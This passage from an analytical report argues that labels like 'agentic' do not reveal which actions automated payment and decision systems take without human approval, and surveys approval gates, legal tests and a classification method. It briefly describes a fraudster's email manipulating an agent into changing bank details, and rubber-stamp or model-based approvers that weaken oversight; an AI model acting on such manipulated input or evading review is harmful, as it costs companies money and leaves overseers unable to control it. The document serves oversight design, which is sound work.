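The ten-level scale fits rules-based automation best because it doesn't depend on how the computer reaches its decisions. Feng and colleagues define an agent as software with at least one AI model, which excludes Build R.

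Build R also exposes a gap in ExxonMobil's framework. Its simple comparison would earn the lowest capability rating, C1, which limits it to A1, where software acts only when a person calls on it. But Build R starts by itself when an invoice arrives and runs within limits people set in advance, which is much closer to A5. Michigan's MiDAS had similarly modest abilities and still accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The gap is understandable because Zheng and colleagues designed their levels for AI agents, but a company that used them for all its automation would have no suitable level for its oldest systems.

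AI-assisted workflows do not fit clearly into one level. Build D matches L1 in that no payment happens without the clerk's approval, but it lacks L1's user-led planning because code determines the order of the steps. It also matches L4, because the system prepares everything and the clerk approves the one consequential action. On ExxonMobil's scale, Build D is at A2 if the clerk makes the payment by pressing the release button, since the model's output is then only advice. It is at A3 if pressing the button approves a payment that the system then makes.

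The agentic label covers the widest range. Every level of Feng and colleagues' scale describes an agent, including L1, where the agent does only what the user has requested or approved. Older definitions are even broader. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents, which have no internal model of the world and respond to events through condition-action rules, so Build R could also be an agent by their definition.

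## Why the label does not show what a system may do

Systems that share any one of the three everyday labels differ widely in what they can do without approval. Tighter definitions would not solve this, because a label describes how a system arrives at its next step, while other parts of the system determine whether that step needs a person's approval.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

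1. The label describes a technique, or what chooses the next step (code written in advance, a person, or a model).
2. Permissions, credentials, approval gates and settings determine which actions can take effect without a person approving them.
3. A company can change these controls and keep the technique, or change the technique and keep the controls.

It follows that nobody can work out from the label alone which actions run unapproved.

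The actions a system can take without specific approval are those its credentials allow, minus any that a gate holds for such approval. Build A's credentials cover emails, record edits and payments of any size, but its gate holds payments above $5,000, so only emails, record edits and payments of $5,000 or less can go ahead without specific approval.

In a rules-based system, the code narrows the list further. Build R's credentials might also allow payments of any size, but its code requests only those that fit its rule. The code that applies the rule is therefore also one of the system's controls. This protection lasts only as long as the code stays the same, and Knight Capital's losses began with a faulty installation of new code.

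A company can easily change a system's controls without changing its technique. If the company lowers Build A's threshold from $5,000 to zero, a $3,000 payment that used to go straight through will wait for a clerk, even though the model, its instructions and its tools stay the same. Feng and colleagues took one agent through all five of their levels in this way, and Anthropic did something similar in the other direction when it changed Claude Code's default settings.

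Suppose the company sets its payment system to reject any payment that a clerk has not released. At first, fixed code prepares the payments. The company then replaces the code with a model that drafts them, and later replaces the model with an agent that also chases missing order numbers. The label changes from rules-based to AI-assisted to agentic, but at every stage no payment runs without a clerk's approval.

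Even the label "AI-assisted workflow" does not show whether the software waits for a person's decision. The usual definition includes a person who is meant to decide, but that is the designer's intention. A setting determines whether the software actually waits, and it can contradict that intention.

### Six hard cases

All six systems in this table could run in the same accounts department. The second column gives the label the company would probably use.

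| System | Label | What executes unapproved | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's draft email that sends itself after 24 hours | AI-assisted | Every email that nobody cancels in time | A delayed action with a veto period |
| A "draft" record that another program picks up and executes | AI-assisted | Whatever the other program does with the record | One automated process in two parts, with standing approval at most |
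| An agent with read-only access | Agentic | Nothing | Research for a person, who decides what to do with it |
| One click that releases 400 drafted payments | AI-assisted | In effect, every payment that the clerk did not examine | Specific approval of the payments examined, nominal approval of the rest |
| A second model that approves an agent's actions | Agentic, with approval | Everything that the second model lets through | An automatic check under standing approval |
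| A person's approval of an agent's plan but not of its steps | Agentic, with human approval | Every step whose details the plan leaves open | Standing approval within the limits of the plan |

Suppose a model drafts an email to a supplier at 4 p.m. on Friday, and the software will send it at 4 p.m. on Saturday. If the clerk who could stop it goes home at five, the 24-hour veto period is only one hour. Ordinary business software can work on such a timer. Salesforce's customer-records software, for example, has "scheduled paths" that run a rule at a date calculated from an event in a record. The software cancels or reschedules the rule if the record changes. This is convenient for reminders, but a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake in a draft might postpone the email without realising that it was going to be sent. To turn the veto period into a gate, the company has to remove the timer,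 so that the software doesn't send a draft nobody has looked at.

The second system is harder to spot because no single part of it looks wrong. A model reads a supplier's email and saves the new bank details in a record marked "draft". An older program copies new bank details into the payment system even when the record is marked as a draft, so the next payment goes to the new account. On Salesforce's platform, for example, a rule can start immediately after a record is created, changed or deleted, so saving a record can be enough to start the next program.

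The teams that run the two systems can truthfully tell an auditor that the model only writes drafts and that the older program only copies records somebody else has created. If nobody knew that the two were connected, nobody gave even standing approval to the combination. The company can fix this by making the older program accept only records that a clerk has approved.

The agent with read-only access can do less without approval than the much simpler Build R, which is the reverse of what their labels suggest. The agent might work for an hour, search thousands of invoices and choose every search itself, but it changes nothing, while Build R pays out money with nobody watching. This holds only if the agent's credentials are really read-only and its searches stay inside the company, since a query to an outside service can disclose data. The agent can still cause harm by misleading the people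 who use it. If it wrongly reports that an invoice is unpaid, a clerk may approve a second payment. The remedies for such bad advice are the same as for AI-assisted work.

A clerk who releases 400 payments with one click may have checked each one first. If the clerk checked them during the day and released them together at five o'clock, every payment has had specific approval. But a clerk who opens the batch at 9:00 and releases it at 9:02 has had an average of only 0.3 seconds for each payment. The company can tell these cases apart only if its software records which payments the clerk opened and for how long, as well as who clicked.

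Some batches need less attention. If all 400 payments are $12 refunds for the same cancelled event, a clerk can reasonably check just the list of recipients and the total. The clerk is still approving a class of payments, but knows what the class contains.

When a second model acts as the approver, the log may show "approved" beside every action even though no person approved any of them. As with Claude Code's automatic check, the company has approved in advance whatever the second model lets through. This may still be safer than having a clerk approve actions in a hurry, but the two models may make the same mistake, especially if both rely on the same forged invoice. If the second model refers doubtful payments to a clerk and the software holds them until the clerk answers, those payments do have a human approval gate.

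The wording of a plan determines how much a person approves by agreeing to it. "Pay Harlow's invoice 2207, $3,400, to the account on file" fixes the recipient, the amount and the account. A clerk who agrees to it has approved that specific payment, provided that the software rejects anything different. "Settle Harlow's outstanding invoices" lets the agent decide which invoices are outstanding and how much to pay. A clerk who agrees to that has approved a purpose, and each payment the agent makes for that purpose has standing approval. Many plans contain both kinds of wording, so one click can give specific approval to the first step and standing approval to the next five.

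### What the label does predict

One objection is that labels are informative. Engineers can list everything a rules-based system will do, but they usually can't do the same for an agent. Salesforce describes the path of its traditional automation as "100% predictable based on record state" and calls its agents probabilistic.

The objection is correct, and it matters for testing. Build R has few boundaries, and a tester can check each one. An invoice for $4,999.99 that matches its order should go through, and one for $5,000 should not. For a $4,000 order, the code should pay an invoice for $4,080 and hold one for $4,080.01.

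Build A's emails have no such boundaries, so testers have to sample its behaviour. Suppose they run 1,000 independent trials and find no email that discloses confidential information. The usual statistical rule divides three by the number of trials, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If Build A sends 50,000 emails a year, that rate would still allow up to about 150 disclosures. The calculation also assumes that the trial messages resemble the ones suppliers will send, which is doubtful if a supplier tries to trick the agent.

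An organisation that knows which kind of system it has therefore knows how to test it and how far to trust the results. It may also learn something about recovery from failure. Salesforce gives its traditional code full control over rollbacks, which undo a half-finished set of database changes, whereas its agents carry out actions as separate steps. If an agent stops halfway through a task, somebody may have to find and undo the completed steps one by one. (A rollback can't recall an email in either case.)

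An engineer can find out what Build A may do without approval as easily as what Build R may do, by listing its tools, its credentials and its one gate. From that list, the engineer can tell that Build A can send any email to any supplier without approval, but cannot predict which emails it will write.

A predictable system can also act without human approval. Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could have predicted that it would produce false debts, but the software issued them without anyone approving each one.

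The label becomes less reliable when a product mixes techniques, as many now do. Salesforce recommends that complicated processes such as insurance claims use a model to plan and fixed code to carry out the transactions. Its customers can also have a fixed sequence call an agent for a single step, or limit an agent to a predefined map of permitted steps. A salesperson could call any of these products "agentic", while an engineer could reasonably call some of them rules-based. Engineers would need to know which parts are fixed and which rely on a model, because they would have to test the fixed parts at their boundaries and the model's parts by sampling.

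A large organisation with hundreds of systems might still use labels to decide which ones to examine first. This is defensible because agents often have several tools and behave unpredictably. It becomes dangerous if the organisation never examines the old payment programs at the bottom of the list.

### When "agentic" means "without people"

A second objection is that some suppliers define an agentic system as one that acts without people. By that definition, the label does describe what runs without human approval, and the argument's first premise is false.

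Suppliers do not agree on this definition. Salesforce defines agentic workflows as automation designed to "reason toward outcomes rather than execute predefined steps". A system could fit this description and still ask for approval before every action. But Slack, which Salesforce owns, says that agentic systems work out their own route to a goal and "keep things moving without human input".

If a supplier calls a product agentic in Slack's sense, it is claiming that the product works without people. That claim may be false, and a buyer can check it only by looking at the product's permissions, gates and settings. Those show what runs without approval, so a buyer who has checked them no longer needs the label.

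The suppliers' own descriptions give buyers reason to check what an agent may do without approval. Slack also uses the weaker phrase "without constant human oversight", which would allow occasional oversight. One of its examples is an agent that gathers approvals when an employee asks for access to software. In the IBM guide *What is agentic automation?*, Stryker defines agents as able to "make decisions and take actions autonomously", but adds that they can ask a person for validation when they are unsure. His accounts payable example is an agent that extracts the data from an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and starts an approval workflow. If a clerk must release the payment at the end of that workflow, the approval works as it does in Build D.

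Most companies that buy an agent will want it to handle some tasks alone and ask about others. A one-sentence definition in a supplier's guide cannot list which, so leaving them out is not dishonest. But a compliance officer who reads "without human input" might forbid a product that can be set to ask before every payment. Another, having read about approval workflows, might permit the same product with its approvals switched off.

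### Relabelled products and false claims

Suppliers also have a commercial reason to use the most fashionable label. The consultancy Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding existing products that lack substantial agentic capabilities. Its examples are AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, which is rules-based software that does repetitive office tasks, often by imitating a person's clicks and typing. In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI suppliers were "real".

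This is a consultancy's estimate, and Gartner's announcement gives neither a method nor a test for what counts as real. Since suppliers disagree about what "agentic" means, a different test could produce a very different number. The estimate is also more than a year old, and models have become much better at long tasks since then. Relabelling continues, however, and Gartner (2026) repeated the warning in May for supply chain planning software.

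A buyer who discovers that an "agent" is really robotic process automation still knows little about how risky it is. The product might have a login to the bank and pay invoices all night under a rule that nobody has reviewed for years, so it could lose the buyer's money by itself. A chatbot whose supplier exaggerated in the same way might be unable to change anything.

American regulators have also pursued exaggerated claims about AI in general, known as AI washing. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen such cases between 2024 and May 2026 by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so corporate buyers can also be misled. The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 but announced three in August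 and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In one, the defendants allegedly rented out AI trading bots that did not exist.

The best-known case about a claim of autonomy concerns Nate, a shopping app. A shopper who found a pair of trainers on any retailer's website could buy them through the app with one tap. Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase. The company told investors the app could do this "without human intervention".

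In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to the indictment the technology never completed purchases consistently. In late 2021 he allegedly had engineers build simple bots to help the contractors, after telling investors that Nate did not use bots. He raised more than $40 million, partly on the basis of his claims about AI.

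Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a less extreme figure from 2022 press reporting, in which sources said people handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions during 2021. Even 60% would be hard to reconcile with Saniger's alleged assurance that the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases".

Saniger has pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), a June note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and a status conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's parallel civil case was also still at an early stage. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so the government's account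 has not yet been fully tested in court.

If the allegations are true, Nate's buyers and investors believed that software was acting alone when people were doing nearly all the work. Safety reviewers usually worry about the opposite error, where a system acts with less human involvement than its label suggests. The shopper's approval was the same either way, since one tap authorised one purchase. But a shopper who trusted the description would not have expected a contractor to handle the order and presumably see the delivery address and payment details.

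After a June 2022 news article questioned Nate's use of AI, Saniger allegedly said that the company relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, labelling data, training and purchases in edge cases. The phrase thus covered both people who help train a model and people who complete purchases in its place. An investor who heard it could not have told from it how many purchases people completed.

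Trying the app would not have revealed this either. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that Nate prioritized investors' orders so that they would appear seamless. An investor who tapped "buy" would have seen a successful purchase whether software or a contractor had made it. Nate measured its automation rate on an internal dashboard, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret.

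## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

Several laws protect people when a computer makes an important decision about them. These laws can still apply when an employee has signed the result, so a company that says it keeps a human in the loop may have to show a court what that human did.

The laws cover decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a loan or blocking a driver from an app. They rarely apply to the invoice examples, because paying a company like Harlow Ltd is not a decision about a person.

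### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

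Adding a person at the end of an automated process is not always enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". Uber later argued in court that humans had been involved in its decisions to dismiss drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court found in 2023 that the human reviews were only a symbolic act.

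In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a harder case, in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

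The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role and counted as a decision in itself.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to OQ, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

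The Court located the decision at a step before the bank's staff became involved, and no person took part in that step. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores in nearly every case. A 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. A lender whose staff often depart from the score could therefore argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

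### A recommendation that staff almost always accept

Suppose a lender's own model processes 1,000 loan applications and recommends approving 800 and refusing 200. A loan officer makes the final decision and overrides its recommendation 50 times, so the officer follows the model in 95% of cases.

Whether the lender resembles the banks in the SCHUFA case also depends on which recommendations the officer changed. If the officer turned 50 recommended refusals into approvals, a quarter of the applicants the model recommended refusing got their loans. If the officer instead turned 50 recommended approvals into refusals, every applicant the model recommended refusing was refused, which is much closer to what the German court described.

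Even then, the officer may have read all 200 files and agreed with the model each time. To show that, the lender would need records of the officer's reviews or results from tests with planted errors.

The lender's process could fall under Article 22 in two ways. If the officer approves recommendations without examining them, the final decision is effectively automated. If the officer examines them but relies heavily on them, a court could follow the SCHUFA judgment and treat the recommendation itself as the decision.

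The second route is less certain because the CJEU was worried about a gap that arises with three parties, whereas a lender that runs its own model can explain it to the applicant. But the Court's point about the score's determining role also applies inside one company. The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong.

The lender could still use the model under Article 22 if it met one of the exceptions and offered the safeguards that go with it. A lender that relied on the officer's signature may not have prepared to do either.

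In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, reported a Dutch fine of about EUR 825 million against Uber. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the company's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions*, a summary by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention. Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*.

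### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions from 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A person's involvement therefore has less effect on whether a decision is allowed and more on whether the organisation must provide safeguards.

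Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which became the Information Commission in September 2026, set out what this means in draft guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
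- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager decides to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement because the manager reviews the data first. In another example, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift. No one reviews the pay decision, so it is solely automated.

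In this report's terms, the ICO asks for approval before execution. A check after the decision has taken effect comes too late. Standing approval generally does not count either, because the ICO says designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement in the decisions it later makes. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's view of limits set in advance.

If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a person made the decision when setting the rule. It is hard to tell which rules are simple enough to be treated this way. Michigan's unemployment software also applied rules that people had chosen, but it evaluated claimants' earnings and answers and concluded that they had committed fraud. That looks like an automated decision under the draft guidance. A fixed fee for anyone who pays a day late is harder to classify, because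 the software uses personal information but hardly evaluates it.

These criteria may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

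### What California requires of a reviewer

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses that use it for significant decisions about consumers. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The definition, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making "or substantially replace" it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

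Human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A doctor who signs a batch of insurance denials at about a second each, as happened at Cigna, may have the knowledge and authority but cannot have done the analysis.

In an earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) had proposed to also include technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as the primary factor. The agency dropped this from the final rules. In California, a loan officer who properly analyses a file and then follows the score has made the decision, even if the score was the main factor. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the same score might count as the decision.

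California also gives some weight to human review after a decision has been carried out. Businesses must normally let consumers opt out of the technology, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) notes an exception where consumers can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. As in Michigan, an appeal helps only people who learn of the decision in time to use it.

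The type of technology used does not affect whether the law counts a decision as made by a person. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA answered a request to mention AI in the definition by pointing out that the rules already cover any technology that replaces human decision-making. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* lists calculators and spreadsheets among the exclusions, provided they do not replace human decisions. A landlord's spreadsheet that ranks applicants and automatically rejects the bottom half would lose the exclusion.

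### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article does not settle whether a person made a decision.

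Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians with AI training still did worse when their AI advice was wrong.

A company can often comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act without having anyone approve each output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, the ability to override or stop the system could be enough. The same system might still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR, and the company would have to comply with both laws.

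The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

According to the Act's preamble, its definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. Software like Michigan's, with decision trees that the agency specified, would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, although its decisions could still count as solely automated under the GDPR.

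### Utah's prescription renewals

A regulator can also decide that an action does not need a person's prior approval. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the health company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Politico reported at the time that the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

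Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class by itself but would pass uncertain cases to a physician. The state's arrangement would give patients standing approval in place of a doctor's decision on each renewal.

The initial review gives only limited assurance. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors would be below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule used earlier for Build A's emails. That would still allow up to about 120 serious errors in 10,000 later renewals. The calculation assumes that the physicians noticed every error and that later patients resembled the first 250.

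The American Medical Association warned that using AI without physician input posed serious risks to patients and physicians. The exclusions address part of this concern by keeping out some of the drugs most open to misuse. They do not protect a patient whose ordinary blood pressure medicine has become unsuitable since the last appointment. That patient depends on the system asking the right questions or referring the case.

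### How the tests compare

| Test | What triggers it | What the reviewer must be able to do | Does it cover fixed rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Review the case meaningfully and change the result | Yes, if they produce such a decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Understand the system, weigh the relevant data and change the result before it takes effect | Yes, except simple rules that involve no evaluation, under the draft guidance |
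| California's rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a person in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | Understand, override and stop the system | Generally not, if people alone defined the rules |

### Chains of small actions

The GDPR, UK and Californian tests work best when someone can identify a specific decision, such as a refused loan. An agent may instead take many small steps that nobody would call a decision.

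Suppose a delivery company uses an agent to run its schedule. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the agent adds a note to the courier's record. The next day it offers the best shifts to couriers without such notes. A week later it moves the courier to a reserve list because she has worked few shifts, and after a month she has lost most of her income. Nobody decided to dismiss her, and unlike Uber's software, the agent never deactivated her account.

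The SCHUFA judgment might help the courier if one early step, such as the note, largely determined what followed. It helps less if ten minor factors each contributed a little, because the agent did not draw strongly on any of them. A test based on the effect on her would cover the second case more easily than one that examines each step.

The ICO appears to favour the broader approach. In October 2026 it asked for evidence on how data protection law should apply to agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because a series of decisions can together have a significant effect on someone. Human input at one step may not count as meaningful involvement. A manager who approved the wording of the agent's message about the reserve list would probably not have reviewed the courier's loss of work.

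The company must still work out where the chain begins and ends, and when a person should step in. Nobody could see the first note's effect if it were reviewed straight away, but waiting a month would be too late to protect the courier's income. The company could have the software hold any change that would cut a courier's expected shifts by more than half, and ask a manager to look at the whole history. In the ICO blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says that guidance informed by the evidence is due in spring 2027.

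The AI Act partly avoids the problem because its duties depend on what a system is for. A system that allocates work according to people's behaviour can be high-risk even if no single step amounts to a decision. But Article 14 would require only that someone be able to oversee the agent, not that a manager approve moving the courier to the reserve list.

Many harmful actions fall outside all four tests. Build A's email to Harlow disclosed a competitor's confidential price, but it was not a decision about a person, and an accounts inbox is not normally a high-risk use of AI. The competitor might sue for breach of confidence, but only after the email had gone out.

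## How to classify a system action by action

Because actions like that email fall outside these laws, a company that wants to know what its systems can do without approval has to work it out for itself, in four steps:

1. List every action that the system's credentials allow, including those nobody intends it to take.
2. For each action, record what chooses it, when a person approves it, whether and how fast anyone can undo it, what limits apply to its value and frequency, and what happens if nobody responds.
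3. Describe the system by the most consequential action it can execute unapproved.
4. Repeat the exercise after any change of settings, tools or model.

### Listing what the credentials allow

A design document lists the intended actions, but a system's credentials often allow more. The login that lets Build A correct a supplier's address may also let it delete the supplier, and it can probably email anyone from its account. An administrator can look up these permissions in the accounting and email systems. A tester can then confirm them by using the agent's credentials to attempt an $8,000 payment in a test copy. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions like this before deployment in its advice on one open-source agent.

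Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard instead of through separate tools. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser. The list of actions to classify therefore includes everything the agent's account can do.

The list should also cover other programs that act on what the system writes, and agents that work together should share one list. Zheng and colleagues rated ExxonMobil's data platform as a whole. Each of its agents had a capability of C3, but together they could find a gap in the data, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which made the whole system C4. In an accounts department, one agent might edit supplier records while another pays invoices. Separate lists would not show that together they can change a supplier's account number and then send money to it.

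For a rules-based system, the company should mark the actions that only the code prevents, such as larger payments by Build R.

### What to record about each action

How the company tests an action depends on whether code, a person or a model chooses it. The entry for approval should record whether a person approves each case beforehand, checks it afterwards, or has only approved a rule. If nobody with authority approved the rule, the entry is "none".

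The entry should also record how long an approval lasts. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. A command with permanent permission has approval before execution the first time and standing approval after that. CodeBuddy can request approval again if a later command looks suspicious, for example if a developer has allowed a command that fetches a web page and a similar one also writes a file.

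An approval gate in the settings doesn't prove that anyone examines the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than its configuration suggests. It recommends running tests with planted errors and collecting evidence such as how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether their screen shows what an action will affect. If this evidence shows that a clerk releases payment drafts without opening them, the company should record the approval as nominal and treat those payments as unapproved.

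To judge reversibility, the company needs to know how soon someone must undo the action to prevent harm. A clerk can restore an old bank account number in a minute, but restoring it on Monday won't recover a payment sent to the new account on Friday. IMDA notes that changes may also be hard to reverse if they create obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

The limits should cover the value of each action, the number of actions in a given period and their total value. Each entry should record whether software enforces the limits or they appear only in the agent's instructions.

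Finally, the company should record what happens if nobody responds. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

### The three invoice builds

The table assumes that the company has checked the credentials and found no actions beyond those already described.

| Action | What chooses it | Approval | Can anyone undo it? | Limits | If nobody responds |
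|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build R pays a matching invoice under $5,000 | Code | Standing | Only through a refund | Under $5,000 each, with no limit on number or total | The payment goes out |
| Build R pays any other invoice | A clerk | Before execution | Only through a refund | None | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Build D pays an invoice | A clerk, from a model's draft | Before execution | Only through a refund | None | The invoice stays unpaid |
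| Build A pays $5,000 or less | The model | Standing | By cancelling before the payment date, then only through a refund | $5,000 each, with no limit on number or total | The payment goes out |
| Build A pays more than $5,000 | The model | Before execution | As above | None | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Build A sends an email | The model | Standing | No | None | The email goes out |
| Build A changes a supplier's address | The model | Standing | Yes, within minutes of someone noticing | None | The change takes effect |
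| Build A changes a supplier's bank details | The model | Standing | The record yes, but payments already sent usually not | None | The change takes effect |

Build R can pay any number of matching invoices without specific approval, up to its limit of $5,000 per invoice. Build D pays nothing without approval, as long as the clerk examines the drafts and the drafting software's login cannot release payments.

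The most consequential action Build A takes without approval is changing a supplier's bank details. Suppose a fraudster writes from an address that looks like Harlow's and says the company has moved to a new bank. Build A updates the record. When Harlow's next invoice arrives, for $8,000, Build A asks a clerk to approve the payment. The clerk sees a genuine invoice, a matching purchase order and the right amount, and approves the payment, which goes to the fraudster.

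The $5,000 limit worked as designed, but it is based on the amount of a payment, and the fraud changed the destination. Smaller payments to Harlow would go to the same account without reaching a clerk. If Build R used the same supplier records, it would pay the fraudster too.

Describing Build A as "an agent that needs human approval for large payments" is accurate, but "an agent that can change any supplier's bank details without approval" is more useful to whoever decides whether to run it. Choosing the worst action takes some judgment, and a company with strict confidentiality agreements might worry more about the emails, so the full list should stay attached to the description.

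### Three calculations

The inventory shows what can happen without approval, but not how much damage to expect. Three simple calculations give a rough estimate. The inputs are invented, except for two catch rates whose sources appear below. A company should replace the inputs with its own figures.

To calculate the exposure before detection, multiply the rate of the actions by their average value and by the time until someone stops them. Suppose a fault makes Build A pay old invoices again, at 40 payments an hour and an average of $1,200 each, and nobody stops it for six hours:

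40 × $1,200 × 6 = $288,000

No single payment exceeds $5,000, so none triggers the approval gate. If an alert led someone to stop the agent after ten minutes, the exposure would fall to $8,000. A daily limit of $20,000 on unapproved payments would cap that day's loss at that amount even if nobody noticed.

Losses continue until the payments stop, which may be well after the first alarm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A changed bank account can take much longer to detect, because the first sign may be a complaint from the real supplier. If that supplier normally receives $30,000 a week and complains after four weeks, one edit has cost $120,000.

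The second calculation shows how much time a reviewer has. If one clerk receives 100 approval requests an hour, each gets:

3,600 seconds ÷ 100 = 36 seconds

This assumes the clerk takes no breaks and does nothing else. If a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk can do only 20 an hour. The company would need five clerks, or would have to stop asking for approval in 80 of the 100 cases and protect those some other way.

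The third calculation estimates how many harmful actions get past the reviewer. Suppose an agent asks for approval 2,000 times in a month and 0.5% of the requests are harmful:

2,000 × 0.5% = 10 harmful requests

| Share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 10 × (1 − 0.136) = about 8.6 |
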